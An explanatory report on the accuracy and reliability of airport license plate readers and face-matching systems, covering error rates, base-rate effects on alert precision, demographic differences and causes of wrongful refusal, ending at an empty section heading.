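# Safety and reliability risks of AI surveillance, license plate recognition and biometric access control in airports

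## How airport systems produce alerts, and why most alerts can be false

Airports use automated systems to read license plates, match faces, monitor video and control doors. Each system takes a measurement, such as a photograph of a plate, and compares it with a stored record or a rule. When the result meets a set condition, the system sends a signal to a gate or an alert to staff. An alert flags a face, plate or event that staff still have to check. The systems serve purposes from parking revenue to border control, and how useful an alert is depends a good deal on which system produced it and what staff intend to do about it.

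A false alert can lead an officer to stop or search someone who has done nothing, and a missed detection can let a wanted person, a stolen car or an impostor through. Much of the evidence on these errors comes from streets, shops and laboratories, and applying a finding about a street camera to a passport gate requires justification.

### The systems and who runs them

A traveller who arrives by car passes the first system, an automated plate reader, before reaching the building. *Legal Implications of Data Collection at Airports* (2021), a National Academies legal survey for US airport operators, describes readers along or above public roads and at the entries and exits of parking structures, with mobile readers in some car parks. Airport police or the operator's landside department, which manages roads, kerbs and parking, runs them, usually with an outside vendor that installs and maintains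 the equipment. Some contracts also have the vendor operate the system, though most police readers need police or police-certified staff.

Similar cameras do different jobs. At a car park exit, the software may only compare the departing plate with the plates that came in to calculate the charge, which doesn't require the owner's name. A police reader compares plates with a list called a hotlist and raises an alert when it finds a match. The hotlist may contain stolen vehicles and vehicles linked to people with outstanding warrants.

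The airport operator or the airport police usually run the cameras inside the terminal. Some of the software only counts people, showing each passenger as an anonymous icon and estimating queue lengths. An error in this software can send staff to the wrong checkpoint, but it does not put anyone under suspicion. Security software raises an alert when a person enters a closed area, a bag is left unattended for too long, or a shape resembles a weapon. Cameras along the perimeter fence do similar work, also mostly for the operator or the police.

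Ownership is more complicated for face matching. In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs the security checkpoints and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs border control. At departure gates, an airline or the airport may supply the camera, while CBP's Traveler Verification Service compares the image with photographs that the Department of Homeland Security already holds from passports, visas and other travel documents. Los Angeles opened boarding gates of this kind in January 2018. Delta Air Lines had launched a self-service bag drop with face matching at Minneapolis/St. Paul in June 2017. In 2021, the National Academies described a private company, CLEAR, that checked its members' fingerprints and irises at kiosks near the checkpoint. CLEAR employees then walked the members to the front of the TSA line.

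Because of this split, the gate agent who deals with a refused passenger may work for an airline that neither chose the algorithm nor holds the stored photograph.

Staff doors are simpler. The airport operator normally issues the badges and runs the locks. A biometric lock compares a person's fingerprint, iris or face with the record for the badge they present.

### From sensor to action

When a car passes a police plate reader on its way to the terminal, the process that can end in a traffic stop has seven steps: sensor, algorithm, score, threshold, message, human check and action. Face and video systems follow much the same sequence, though the details of each step differ.

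Some license plate readers use a trigger device that detects a vehicle and sets off photographs of its front and rear. Others, which the National Academies describe as the growing trend, run software on a video stream to extract the frames that contain a plate. A trigger can fail to fire, and dirt, glare or a bad angle can spoil the image. The quality of a face image depends heavily on whether the person is cooperating, and people who pass a security camera may not know it is there. The National Academies associate good images with a subject who voluntarily faces a good camera at close range and in good light, and they add that light matters especially for contrast on darker skin.

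The algorithm then converts the image into data that a computer can compare. A plate becomes a string of characters, and a face becomes a template, which is a set of numbers derived from the image. A misread occurs when the reader gets a character wrong, such as outputting an 8 where the plate has a B. A single misread can cause two errors, because the log then shows a car that never came and omits the one that did.

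Plate readers then commonly attach a confidence figure to each reading, and face matchers compute a similarity score, which measures how alike two face images are. The National Academies' *Accuracy of Facial Recognition*, an appendix to a primer on airport biometrics, explains that the score never reaches a 100% match because the light, the camera and the person's appearance change between enrolment and the live photograph. For example, the person may have aged or put on glasses or a mask. The National Academies also note that matching gets worse when the stored reference image is outdated or low in resolution or contrast. The score can therefore be low for two pictures of the same person, or high for two people who look alike.

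Someone has to choose the threshold, the score above which the system declares a match or raises an alert. A plate reader also needs a rule for how closely a reading must match a hotlist entry. The usual mistake is to reuse a setting that suited another site, camera or purpose.

The alert then appears on a screen in a control room or patrol car. It can be wrong even if every earlier step worked, because the list entry may be wrong. For example, a car may still be listed as stolen after its owner has recovered it. A correct alert can also be useless if it arrives after the car has left or lacks the photograph the officer needs.

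At the human check, the officer compares the plate in the photograph with the text of the alert, and perhaps the colour and make of the car with the registration record. The Airport Cooperative Research Program's *Evolving AI Solutions for Airports, Part II* (2024) advises operators to plan to always have someone available to verify any AI result. This advice is sound, but having someone available is not enough, because people who check a machine's output tend to accept it.

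The last step is the action, which may be a closer look, a question, a stop, a search or a refusal. A police case from outside airports shows how the final two steps can fail together. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes the arrest of Christopher Gatlin, whom face recognition had picked out from a grainy photograph of a hooded, partly hidden face. The photograph was too poor for a reliable identification, and the police arrested him without corroborating evidence, which a better algorithm would not have supplied.

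Each stage of the system can miss wanted people, and these misses accumulate. In an invented example, a camera gets a usable image of 95% of the wanted people who pass, and the software matches 95% of those images correctly, so together they detect about 90%. If a reviewer then wrongly dismisses one in ten correct alerts, the share detected falls to about 81%. A vendor's figure for the algorithm covers only the matching step.

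### Error rates and the threshold

Face matching comes in two forms. Verification (1:1) compares a live face with one reference image to test a claimed identity. Identification (1:N) compares a live face with a gallery of N people to find which of them it matches, if any. Each form has its own error rates, and a more general pair of rates applies to plate readers and video software. Most of the confusion about these rates comes from losing track of their denominators, so the table lists the denominators in a separate column.

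| Rate | Out of all | Share that |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate (FMR) | comparisons between two different people | the system wrongly calls a match |
| False non-match rate (FNMR) | comparisons of the same person | the system wrongly calls a non-match |
| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | searches for people not in the gallery | still return a match |
| False negative identification rate (FNIR) | searches for people in the gallery | fail to return the right person |
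| Detection rate | wanted people, vehicles or real events | raise an alert |
| False alert rate | people, vehicles or scenes of no interest | raise an alert anyway |
| Precision | alerts | are correct |
| Base rate | people, vehicles or scenes examined | are the ones sought |

Airport documents often also use the terms false acceptance rate and false rejection rate. The National Academies define these as the shares of passengers whom the system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects. They are closely related to FMR and FNMR but are not the same numbers. For example, a gate that allows three attempts gives both legitimate travellers and impostors two more chances to match.

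Raising the threshold reduces false matches between strangers but rejects more genuine pairs, and lowering it does the reverse. With the same cameras, algorithm and people, no threshold setting reduces both errors. Very strict settings also slow the queue, because rejected travellers try again and then go to a desk.

*Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, reports results from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face matching algorithms on large image collections. Iris ID's algorithm came out slightly better than the middle of a field of more than 350. In its best category, with the threshold set so that one comparison in a million between strangers matches (an FMR of 0.000001), about one genuine comparison in 93 fails (an FNMR of 0.0108).

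The calculations from here on assume an airport with 100,000 travellers and 40,000 vehicles a day. If every traveller went through one such comparison, the gates would refuse about 1,080 legitimate travellers a day. The better algorithms in the test would refuse fewer, and some of those refused would pass on a second attempt. But anyone who asks for a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million should find out how many refusals to expect with it.

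In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), the false positive rate for identification depends on the gallery size N and the threshold T. The false negative rate depends on N, T and the number of candidates examined, R. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without N and T. NIST (2021) calls a search investigation when T is zero. Every such search returns the nearest faces, whether or not the person is in the gallery, and a human has to sort through them. When T is above zero, NIST calls the search identification, and it can return no candidates. An airport that wants alerts needs identification. If staff treat the top candidate from an investigative search as an alert, they have in effect removed the threshold.

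Who is harmed by a false positive depends on how the system is used. At a passport gate or a staff door, a false match admits an impostor, which harms whoever relied on the check, while the passport's real holder notices nothing. On a watchlist, a false match stops an innocent person. This is why the National Academies' airport primer warns that a false positive could let a passenger cross a border or board a plane illegally, while the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) warns that false matches can damage an individual's civil liberties.

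False negatives also affect different people in each system. At the passport gate, they send an honest traveller to a desk, while on a watchlist they let a wanted person through. A proposal to "set the threshold high, to be safe" is therefore ambiguous, because a high threshold at the gate keeps impostors out but lengthens queues, whereas on a watchlist it protects bystanders from false matches but misses more wanted people.

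A closed gallery holds people whom the airport expects to appear, such as today's passengers on a flight. Most people checked against an open gallery, such as a police watchlist, are not in it. Even with a closed gallery, the system can reject a passenger with a valid ticket because they never enrolled and it has no template for them. The National Academies count that rejection as correct, but the passenger still needs a member of staff to let them through.

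The consequences of a misread plate also depend on how the system is used. At a barrier that opens for authorised vehicles, a misread can let in an unauthorised van. When the system checks plates against a hotlist, a misread can lead police to stop a family on its way to a flight.

### Why laboratory rates do not carry over

Published error rates for biometric systems come from three kinds of test defined by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. A technology evaluation runs algorithms on previously collected images (ISO/IEC, 2007). It can produce huge numbers of comparison scores with little effort and shows how well an algorithm can tell people apart in principle. NIST's rankings are technology evaluations. A scenario evaluation also tests the sensor, with the system processing live test subjects in real time at a mock-up. An operational evaluation measures a working system at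 its own site, with its own users. ISO/IEC (2012) sets out the metrics for operational evaluations and the data an operator may keep to monitor performance, but it leaves out vulnerability testing. A good operational result therefore doesn't show whether the system can resist someone using a mask or a doctored photograph.

A technology evaluation holds constant nearly everything that varies in a terminal. It uses existing images, so it cannot measure the effect of afternoon sun through the terminal's glass or of a traveller looking down at a phone. The National Academies list uniform lighting and protection from backlight among the things installers may have to adjust after the equipment is in place, which suggests that performance depends a lot on the site. The airport's gallery will also differ in size from the one in the test, and the operator may choose another threshold. The National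 Academies note that error rates can vary by demographic group and from person to person, so an average over the people in a test collection may be a poor estimate for a particular airport's travellers.

The National Academies report matching accuracy above 99 percent for the best facial recognition algorithms, provided the software can detect both eyes. The Federation of American Scientists cites error rates of about one in 1,000, depending on conditions, and describes modern systems as highly accurate in controlled, cooperative settings such as passport verification. These are the best published figures, and there is no reason to doubt them, but among airport uses they apply best to passport gates, where the subject is willing and the reference photograph is decent, and less well to cameras on concourse ceilings.

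Operational tests have their own weakness because the operator doesn't know for certain which of the system's decisions are correct. An operator can count wrongful refusals, because those people turn up at the desk with valid documents, but an impostor who gets through leaves the same record as any other passenger. The airport primer suggests checking the false rejection rate once a system has run for some time, but mentions no such check for false acceptances. To measure false acceptances, an operator has to send in testers with other people's documents or use scenario tests. Operators also can't tell from normal use how many people on a watchlist the system misses, but they can measure this by adding consenting volunteers to the list and having them walk through the hall.

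Whether an alert is right depends most on the base rate, the share of travellers or vehicles that are actually being sought. No laboratory can supply this figure, however good its images.

### How many alerts are right

Let $b$ be the base rate, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alert rate. Out of $N$ travellers, $Nb$ are on the list, and $Nbd$ of those raise an alert. The remaining $N(1-b)$ are not on the list, and they raise $N(1-b)f$ false alerts between them. Precision is the number of correct alerts over the number of all alerts, and the $N$ cancels:

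$$\text{precision} = \frac{bd}{bd + (1-b)f}$$

Suppose that one person on a watchlist passes through the example airport each day, a base rate of 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that the system detects 90% of listed people and raises one false alert per 1,000 other travellers. That false alert rate is plausible. By NIST's approximation, false positives grow in proportion to the size of the watchlist, so a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million against a watchlist of 1,000 faces produces about one false alert per 1,000 travellers.

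On an average day the system then raises 0.9 correct alerts, and the other 99,999 travellers trigger about 100 false ones. Precision is 0.9 divided by 100.9, or about 0.9%. An officer who responds to every alert will stop roughly 111 unlisted travellers for every listed one.

Overall accuracy is nearly meaningless when the thing sought is rare. The same system gives the right output for 99.9% of travellers, and its vendor could truthfully advertise that. But a system that never raised an alert would be more accurate, because it would be wrong about only one traveller in 100,000.

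The alert is strong evidence by most standards. It multiplies the odds that the person is on the list by $d/f$, here 0.9 divided by 0.001, or 900. But those odds start at 1 to 99,999, so after the alert they are still only about 1 to 111.

Improving detection hardly helps. If the system caught every listed person, precision would rise only from 0.89% to 0.99%. The false alert rate is what counts:

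| False alert rate | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 47% |

The table holds detection at 90% in every row, which makes the lower rows look too favourable. An operator who reaches their lower false alert rates by raising the threshold will also lose some correct alerts. Even in the last row, with one false alert in 100,000 travellers, an alert is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

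A higher base rate can raise precision as much as a better algorithm can. Suppose that 4 of the 40,000 daily vehicles are on a hotlist, ten times the rate for listed travellers, and that the detection and false alert rates are the same. The plate readers then raise 3.6 correct alerts and 40 false ones a day, for a precision of about 8%. That is about nine times the precision for travellers, with no improvement in the technology. A precision figure from one site or a busy week should therefore not be applied to another site or week without its base rate.

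The same formula applies to refusals at identity checks, with impostors in place of listed people. If 10 impostors a day tried the gates that wrongly refused 1,080 honest travellers a day, and the gates refused all 10, about 0.9% of refusals would involve an impostor. Most refusals would be of honest travellers, because of a bad photograph or bad light, so staff who treated each one as suspected fraud would nearly always be wrong.

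Any precision calculated in advance depends on a guess, because nobody knows how many listed people pass through an airport. The only ones on record are those who were caught. If error rates vary from person to person, some travellers will falsely match the same watchlist entry on trip after trip while most never match anything, and an average of one in 1,000 does not show this. The formula also counts an alert as correct whenever the person or plate matches the list, even if the list is wrong and the alert gives no grounds for action.

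### When an alert justifies acting

Low precision does not by itself make an alert useless, because some actions cost next to nothing when they turn out to be mistaken. Let $p$ be the probability that the alert is right, $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of acting wrongly and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of failing to act on a real threat. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Acting is the cheaper course only when

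$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss and a wrongful action do equal harm, acting on an alert is justified only when the alert is more likely to be right than wrong. At the watchlist's precision of 0.9%, acting is justified only if a miss does more than about 111 times as much harm as a wrongful action.

Acting on an alert can mean several things, each with its own $C_{\text{false}}$. Suppose this is 1 for a second look at the images and 500 for a wrongful stop (a missed flight, a public search, an officer away from other work), while missing a person counts as 10,000. These numbers are invented, and only their ratios matter. A stop then requires at least a 4.8% probability that the match is correct, and a second look requires about 0.01%. The alert alone gives a probability of 0.9%, which justifies a second look but not a stop.

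Having a person review each alert before anyone is stopped raises $p$, the probability that an alert is correct. Suppose the reviewer confirms 90% of correct alerts and rejects 95% of false ones. Each day, 0.81 correct alerts and 5 false ones would remain, so $p$ would rise to about 14%, enough under these costs to justify a stop. Stopping everyone who triggers an alert would cost about 50,000 units a day in wrongful stops, while ignoring every alert would cost 9,000 in misses. Reviewing alerts first would cost about 3,500: about 100 for the reviews, 2,500 for five wrongful stops and 900 for correct alerts that the reviewer rejected.

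That result depends on the reviewer, and 95% is a generous assumption. The false alerts that reach a reviewer are pairs of similar faces, which people also find hard to tell apart. If the reviewer rejected only half of them, precision after review would be 1.6%, and a stop would again be unjustified. A better review uses information the algorithm did not, such as a travel document, a date of birth or the make of the car. Even without this information, reviewing 101 alerts a day at five minutes each takes more than eight hours of staff time.

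The rule already accounts for the gravity of a threat through $C_{\text{miss}}$. If a miss is more than 111 times as harmful as a wrongful stop, the rule justifies stopping everyone who triggers an alert. Above a ratio of about 999,000, it justifies stopping every traveller, because the system misses 0.1 listed people a day among some 99,900 others who raise no alert. Airports similarly screen every bag, because a bomb would be catastrophic and scanning places very little burden on each passenger. The case for universal screening depends as much on that small burden as on the gravity of the threat, so it does not extend to detaining people.

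It is harder to agree on who should set the weights given to a missed threat and a wrongful stop. An airport or police force faces inquiries and press coverage when it misses a threat, but a wrongful stop mostly harms the traveller, who has no say in the threshold. An agency that counts only its own losses will therefore set $C_{\text{false}}$, the weight given to a wrongful stop, too low and stop too many people. The law may also forbid a stop even when the calculation supports it.

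## Face matching at checkpoints, borders and boarding gates

Identity checks are the easiest task for face matching software in airports, because the traveller wants to be recognised, stands close to the camera, and has a reference photograph in hand or on file. The United States uses two main designs. At security checkpoints, the TSA compares the traveller's face with the photograph on their identity document. At borders and boarding gates, CBP searches for the face among photographs of the people it expects that day.

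### Comparing a face with an identity document

The TSA's machine is CAT-2, the second version of its Credential Authentication Technology, which adds a camera to a document reader. The agency had more than 2,100 CAT-2 units with face recognition by early 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of congressional push for TSA biometrics reform*.

The traveller presents a driving licence or passport, and the machine reads it and checks its security features. The machine also retrieves the traveller's flight and screening status from Secure Flight, the TSA programme that checks passenger names against government watchlists. A camera photographs the traveller, and software finds the face in the photograph and compares it with the portrait on the document, a process called 1:1 verification. The officer's screen shows the result with the traveller's details, and the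 officer decides whether to let the person through.

After a non-match, the officer can take another photograph or compare the traveller with the document by eye. If the officer still has doubts, the traveller may have to produce a second document or go through a longer identity check. Travellers can also decline the photograph and have the officer check by eye instead.

Face comparison can verify a traveller's identity only if the document is genuine. A forged licence with the bearer's own photograph will match very well, so only the document reader or an alert officer can catch it.

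### Searching the day's passengers

Before passengers reach the gate, the airline sends CBP its passenger list. CBP collects the photographs the government already holds of those people, and its Traveler Verification Service (TVS) turns them into a temporary gallery of templates. At the gate, the camera sends a live photograph to TVS, which searches the gallery and returns the best candidate if the score clears the threshold. This is identification (1:N) against a closed gallery. At many gates, a match replaces both the boarding pass and the passport check.

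The gate agent sees little more than a match or a non-match. After a non-match, the agent scans the boarding pass, compares the passenger with the passport, and calls a CBP officer if doubt remains. Travellers arriving in the country deal directly with a CBP officer, who can question them, send them for a longer inspection, or take fingerprints from non-citizens.

When a face match fails, an airline agent has less information than a CAT-2 officer. The officer holds the document whose portrait failed to match, but the agent usually can't see the stored photograph, and so can't tell whether the match failed because of an old visa picture or because the sun was behind the passenger. The passenger's photograph may also be missing from the gallery because of a late flight change or an error in the airline's data, a problem that a better algorithm wouldn't fix.

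A larger gallery raises the risk of a false match. With a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, a search among the 300 passengers on one flight has about a 0.03% chance of falsely matching someone. At the same setting, the chance would be nearly 10% for a search among all 100,000 daily travellers at the example airport. Reducing it to 0.03% would require an FMR of about three in a billion, and a threshold that strict would reject more genuine travellers. Limiting each gallery to a single flight is therefore a sensible design.

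That arithmetic assumes passengers are random strangers, but families fly together, and the gallery for a flight from Seoul or Lagos is full of people of similar ancestry, who falsely match one another more often than random pairs do. If the FMR among the passengers on one flight were ten times the nominal rate, about one passenger on a flight of 300 would falsely match somebody. Most of these false matches would do no harm, because the passenger's own photograph would score higher. The risk is greatest for passengers whose photograph is poor or missing.

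### What the Department's tests measured

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the parent of both agencies, published test results for its main uses of face recognition on 17 January 2025. According to HSToday's *Results of 2024 Report on DHS’s Use of Facial Recognition*, the department's Science and Technology Directorate tested the most significant uses at its Maryland Test Facility. In the ISO/IEC terms, these were scenario evaluations, which used real equipment and live volunteers rather than actual passengers.

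Nextgov/FCW's *TSA's facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) reports that CAT-2's face capture and face matching each worked more than 99% of the time. The whole process took an average of 23 seconds per person. At the border, MeriTalk reports that CBP's touchless portals for Global Entry, a programme for pre-approved travellers, matched 97% of volunteers aged 18 to 30 and more than 99% of those in other age groups.

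The weakest figures came from a prototype lane called the TSA PreCheck Touchless Identity Solution. This lane uses CBP's gallery search at a security checkpoint so that pre-approved passengers need not show a document. The matching worked well, but the software that must find a face in the picture before it can be matched succeeded only 88% to 97% of the time, according to ExecutiveGov's *Report Details Accuracy, Reliability of DHS Facial Recognition Tech*. The TSA added a manual step for taking the photograph while work on new detection algorithms continued.

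| System and step | Volunteers | Success | Failures per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-2, matching | all | over 99% | under 10 |
| CAT-2, matching | Black or African American | 98% | about 20 |
| Global Entry portals, matching | aged 18 to 30 | 97% | about 30 |
| Global Entry portals, matching | other ages | over 99% | under 10 |
| Touchless PreCheck lane, face detection | range of results | 88% to 97% | 30 to 120 |

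At 88% detection and 99% matching, the touchless lane would recognise about 87% of its users without help.

NIST's tests on stored images found a roughly similar error rate for matching, with Iris ID's mid-ranking algorithm failing on about 1.1% of genuine pairs. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the images differ and DHS may have used a different threshold. But they suggest that 1% is a reasonable planning figure for an ordinary system, and that a buyer can do better by choosing the algorithm carefully.

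If every traveller at the example airport went through one comparison, a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 1% would produce 1,000 wrongful refusals a day. At two minutes each, the manual checks would take about 33 hours of staff time. Photographing refused travellers again would reduce the number to about ten if failures were random, but some causes persist between attempts, such as a nine-year-old passport photograph. The number of people sent to the desk would therefore be between ten and 1,000, and an operator should ask the supplier for the failure rate after the last permitted attempt as well as after the first.

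Success rates for genuine travellers don't measure how many impostors the machine would accept. Volunteers at a test facility also aren't rushing for a flight or carrying a child, as travellers in a terminal may be. TSA and DHS officials told Nextgov/FCW that they also conduct limited field testing of CAT-2, and that the Science and Technology Directorate reviews the data for an independent analysis of match performance. Field testing could show how much worse the machine performs in a real terminal, at least for wrongful refusals.

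### Differences between groups

In the CAT-2 tests, Black volunteers had the lowest matching rate, at 98%, yet the Department concluded that results did not vary significantly by age, gender, race or skin tone. Both can be true, because a drop from 99% to 98% doubles the number of people the machine rejects but is hard to establish with a few hundred volunteers. If a group of 400 had a true failure rate of 1%, about four people would be expected to fail. Chance alone would produce eight or more failures, a matching rate of 98% or lower, in about one test in twenty.

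ExecutiveGov adds that the test behind the CBP results could detect differences of 5% or more, which is why the Department said it would keep monitoring them. If that means percentage points, this is a serious limit for a system this accurate. One group could fail 1% of the time and another 5%, five times as often, and the four-point gap would be smaller than the test was designed to detect. "No significant difference" here means that any gap is probably smaller than five points, so some groups may still face a higher risk of refusal than others.

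NIST can look for smaller differences because it works with millions of stored images. Its 2019 study of demographic effects, by Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka, compared 189 algorithms and found that false match rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually varied by a factor below three. In 1:1 matching, false match rates were highest for people from West and East Africa and East Asia, lowest for Eastern Europeans, and higher for women than for men. Several algorithms from Chinese developers did not show the higher rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training images affect these rates. In photographs taken at border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had more false non-matches.

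These algorithms are older, and overall error rates have fallen since. NIST also found in 2019 that algorithms differed widely, and that some identification (1:N) algorithms had no detectable gap in false matches between groups. An airport therefore needs the figures for its own algorithm and version, which NIST now publishes by group in its continuing tests.

At a checkpoint, a higher false non-match rate (FNMR) for a group sends more of its members to the manual desk, while a higher false match rate (FMR) makes it easier for an impostor to use the passport of someone from the same group. No traveller will complain about a high FMR, so it can persist for years unless somebody tests for it. An airport that judges fairness only by complaints or refusals will miss this larger problem.

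### Causes of wrongful refusal

Many refusals start with a poor live photograph. Glare on glasses can hide the eyes, which the algorithm relies on heavily. A bright window behind the traveller makes the camera darken the whole picture, so the face loses detail. People look down at a phone or turn towards a child, or their face is too high or too low for the camera's field of view. Turning the head changes the visible distances between features, which changes the template. Staff can often fix these problems by asking the traveller to look up or take off their glasses.

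A face match can fail because of the reference photograph. An adult's US passport is valid for ten years, during which ageing, weight change, illness or surgery can alter a face considerably. Children's faces change faster. The portrait on a licence is small, and the patterned security laminate over it can reflect light when the machine scans it. CBP's gallery partly avoids these problems because it can hold more than one photograph of a person, including recent ones from earlier border crossings. If a traveller fails to match on every trip, the reference photograph is probably the cause, and a new document may help more than a better camera.

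The software can also select the wrong face. In The Independent's *Indonesian AI passport gates block man after mistaking him for David Bowie*, Terry Bezant describes trying five times at three automatic gates at Denpasar airport in Bali. He kept getting an on-screen message to consult an official, but he could see none. His wife then noticed that his T-shirt had a large picture of the young David Bowie on it. He got through after covering it with a fleece.

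The couple's explanation is an inference, since nobody outside the immigration service has seen the gate's records, but it is convincing because covering the shirt solved the problem after five failures. Face detection software looks for facial patterns, which a printed portrait also has. If the software then picks the largest or sharpest face in the frame, it can pick the one on the T-shirt. It can also pick the wrong face when a parent carries a child or the next person in the queue stands too close.

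Designers can reduce the problem by measuring depth to distinguish a head from a flat picture, or by blocking the comparison until only one face is in view. A specific message, such as "More than one face detected", would also help. Bezant would have known what to do after reading that, whereas the instruction to find an official was useless because none was there.

Twins cause a different difficulty, which can arise even with perfect photographs. A case at Mumbai airport in January 2026 illustrated the problem. In a 2022 study of twins, NIST found that face matching algorithms generally could not tell identical twins apart at normal thresholds. In verification (1:1), this seldom leads to a refusal, because each twin matches their own passport, but each would probably match the other's passport too.

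Boarding gates are more difficult when both twins are on the flight, because the gallery then contains two templates that match each of them almost equally well. If the system accepts the top score, it may record the wrong twin as boarded and then reject the second twin as already on the plane. If it requires a clear gap between the best and second-best candidates, it will refuse both. The agent then has to read the first name or passport number, since twins normally share a date of birth.

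### Whether the programme improves security

The TSA justifies face matching as a way to catch impostors who travel on someone else's genuine document. A traveler's identity determines how closely the agency screens them and whether they may fly at all. Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems* gives the rest of the argument, which is that replacing manual comparison with automated matching reduces human error, speeds up the check and lowers the risk of fraud. In August 2018, within days of introducing the technology at Washington Dulles, CBP reported stopping a man whose face did not match his French passport and finding a Congolese identity card in his shoe.

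In *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by the Transportation Security Administration* (2025), the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, examined the TSA's face recognition programme. The report came from the staff because the Board had only one member left, Beth Williams, and no quorum. The staff recommended that face recognition at checkpoints remain voluntary (EPIC, *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA’s Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary*, 2025). They also found that the DHS Chief Privacy Officer had not carried out a privacy compliance review that the Department's Directive 026-11 required. The TSA had published no schedule for such reviews and had not promised to disclose their results to oversight bodies.

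It was also unclear whether the directive still applied, and the staff asked DHS to clarify. Whether it applies affects accuracy as well as privacy, because the directive requires DHS to test its face recognition systems for bias.

Critics took the report as support for their position. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told The Record that the report notes "little — if any — evidence" that the technology makes travel safer or more efficient. The Record also quotes a passage in which the staff write that automated capture and matching increase the system's "efficiency and speed". The two claims are compatible, because faster matching does not necessarily speed up the checkpoint. If the baggage scanner is the bottleneck, passengers wait there instead. The Department's average of 23 seconds per person would support a claim of efficiency only if compared with the time officers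 take to do the same job by eye.

Critics are right that there is little public evidence on how much face matching improves security. The machine should be compared with an officer who checks small portraits against strangers' faces hundreds of times a shift, though critics sometimes compare it with perfection. People are surprisingly bad at this task. Suppose that ten impostors a day come through the example airport, and that officers would catch six by eye and nine with the machine. Supporters should then credit the programme with three catches a day, not nine. If only one impostor came through each month, the same improvement would add about four catches a year. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are unknown. The Dulles arrest shows that a machine can catch an impostor, but an officer might have caught that man anyway.

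The right to decline a face scan further complicates the security case, because an impostor can ask for a manual check instead, which is the comparison the machine was meant to improve. Supporters can reply that few people decline, so officers can look harder at those who do. That works only if officers actually look harder, which is difficult to reconcile with a promise that travellers who decline will suffer no disadvantage. A mandatory scan would stop impostors from avoiding the camera, but the PCLOB staff evidently thought it would restrict liberty too much.

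There is dispute over how voluntary the programme is in practice. For *Comply to Fly?*, the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, asked travellers to report their experiences of TSA face scans and told them about their right to opt out. Biometric Update's *Report calls for halt to TSA’s facial recognition experiment* says that hundreds responded, from 91 US airports, and that the League wants the TSA to stop using the technology pending public debate. The League also asked for a dedicated complaints procedure by December 2025. People who answer such a campaign are probably more critical than the average passenger, so their reports can show that bad treatment happens but not how common it is. Accuracy tests would not capture such complaints. A Senate bill would go less far than the League wants, making a human check the default and letting travellers choose face recognition instead.

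A well-designed experiment could settle much of the security question. The TSA could send testers with other people's documents through randomly chosen lanes, some with face matching and some without, and count how many get through each type. It could publish the difference without revealing details that would help an attacker. In November 2024 Senator Jeff Merkley asked the Department of Homeland Security's Inspector General to evaluate the programme. DHS OIG (2025) replied in January that it had reviewed his concerns as part of its work planning, and the office has since opened an audit that covers whether the technology improves screening. Until such a comparison exists, there is fairly strong evidence that the machines usually recognise the right person but only weak evidence that they make flying safer.

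### Matching people as they walk

In 2026, US airports and the UK's e-gates are moving towards walk-through matching, in which cameras photograph travellers as they approach and those the system recognises need not stop. This could shorten queues, but much of a CAT-2 machine's accuracy comes from having the traveller stand still and look at the camera, which a walk-through system does not require.

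A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 14 millimetres during an exposure of a hundredth of a second. Movement straight towards the camera causes little blur, but the eyes and mouth blur if the head turns or the camera is mounted to one side. A shorter exposure reduces the blur but lets in less light, which lowers contrast, especially on darker skin. Travellers who don't know where the camera is won't look at it, and people in front hide those behind them.

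One advantage of photographing travellers in motion is that the software can pick the sharpest of many pictures. A camera that takes 30 frames a second for three seconds produces 90, so one blink doesn't ruin the attempt. But searching every frame would give each traveller more chances of a false match, so the operator has to set the threshold for the whole walk rather than for a single picture.

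In 2020, DHS tested camera systems for this sort of fast, unattended processing on 582 volunteers at the Maryland facility. When the volunteers wore no masks, the median combination of camera and algorithm identified about 93% of them, and the best identified nearly all. At the example airport, a 93% rate would leave 7,000 travellers a day unidentified, compared with 1,000 at a 1% FNMR. Cameras and algorithms have improved since, so the median is probably better now. The gap between the median and the best is the more lasting result, because every combination was tested on the same volunteers in the same building.

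CBP is attempting a harder form of face matching at land borders. According to comments by EPIC, a privacy group that opposes the plan, the agency proposes to photograph people inside an estimated two million vehicles a year, moving at under 20 miles per hour, and to match the pictures through TVS. At 20 miles per hour, a face travels about nine centimetres during an exposure of a hundredth of a second, more than half its own width, which would blur the picture. Windscreen glare and passengers in the back seat add to the difficulty. Results from those lanes would be a poor guide to performance in an airport corridor, where people move at walking pace and nothing stands between them and the camera.

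Airports should also check how a supplier counts failures in a walk-through system. A checkpoint machine records a match or a non-match for every person who steps up to it, but a corridor system may record nothing for someone whose face the camera didn't capture, and the error rate will then leave that person out. The operator needs an independent count of the people who entered, from a floor sensor or a video review, and should divide the number of successful matches by that count.

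The system also has to attach each result to the right person. At a gate with a barrier, a non-match keeps the barrier shut and the traveller in place. In an open corridor, the traveller may be several metres further on by the time the result arrives, so staff have to find them in a moving group. If two sisters are walking side by side, the officer is as likely to stop the wrong one as the right one.

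## Face recognition against watchlists in public areas

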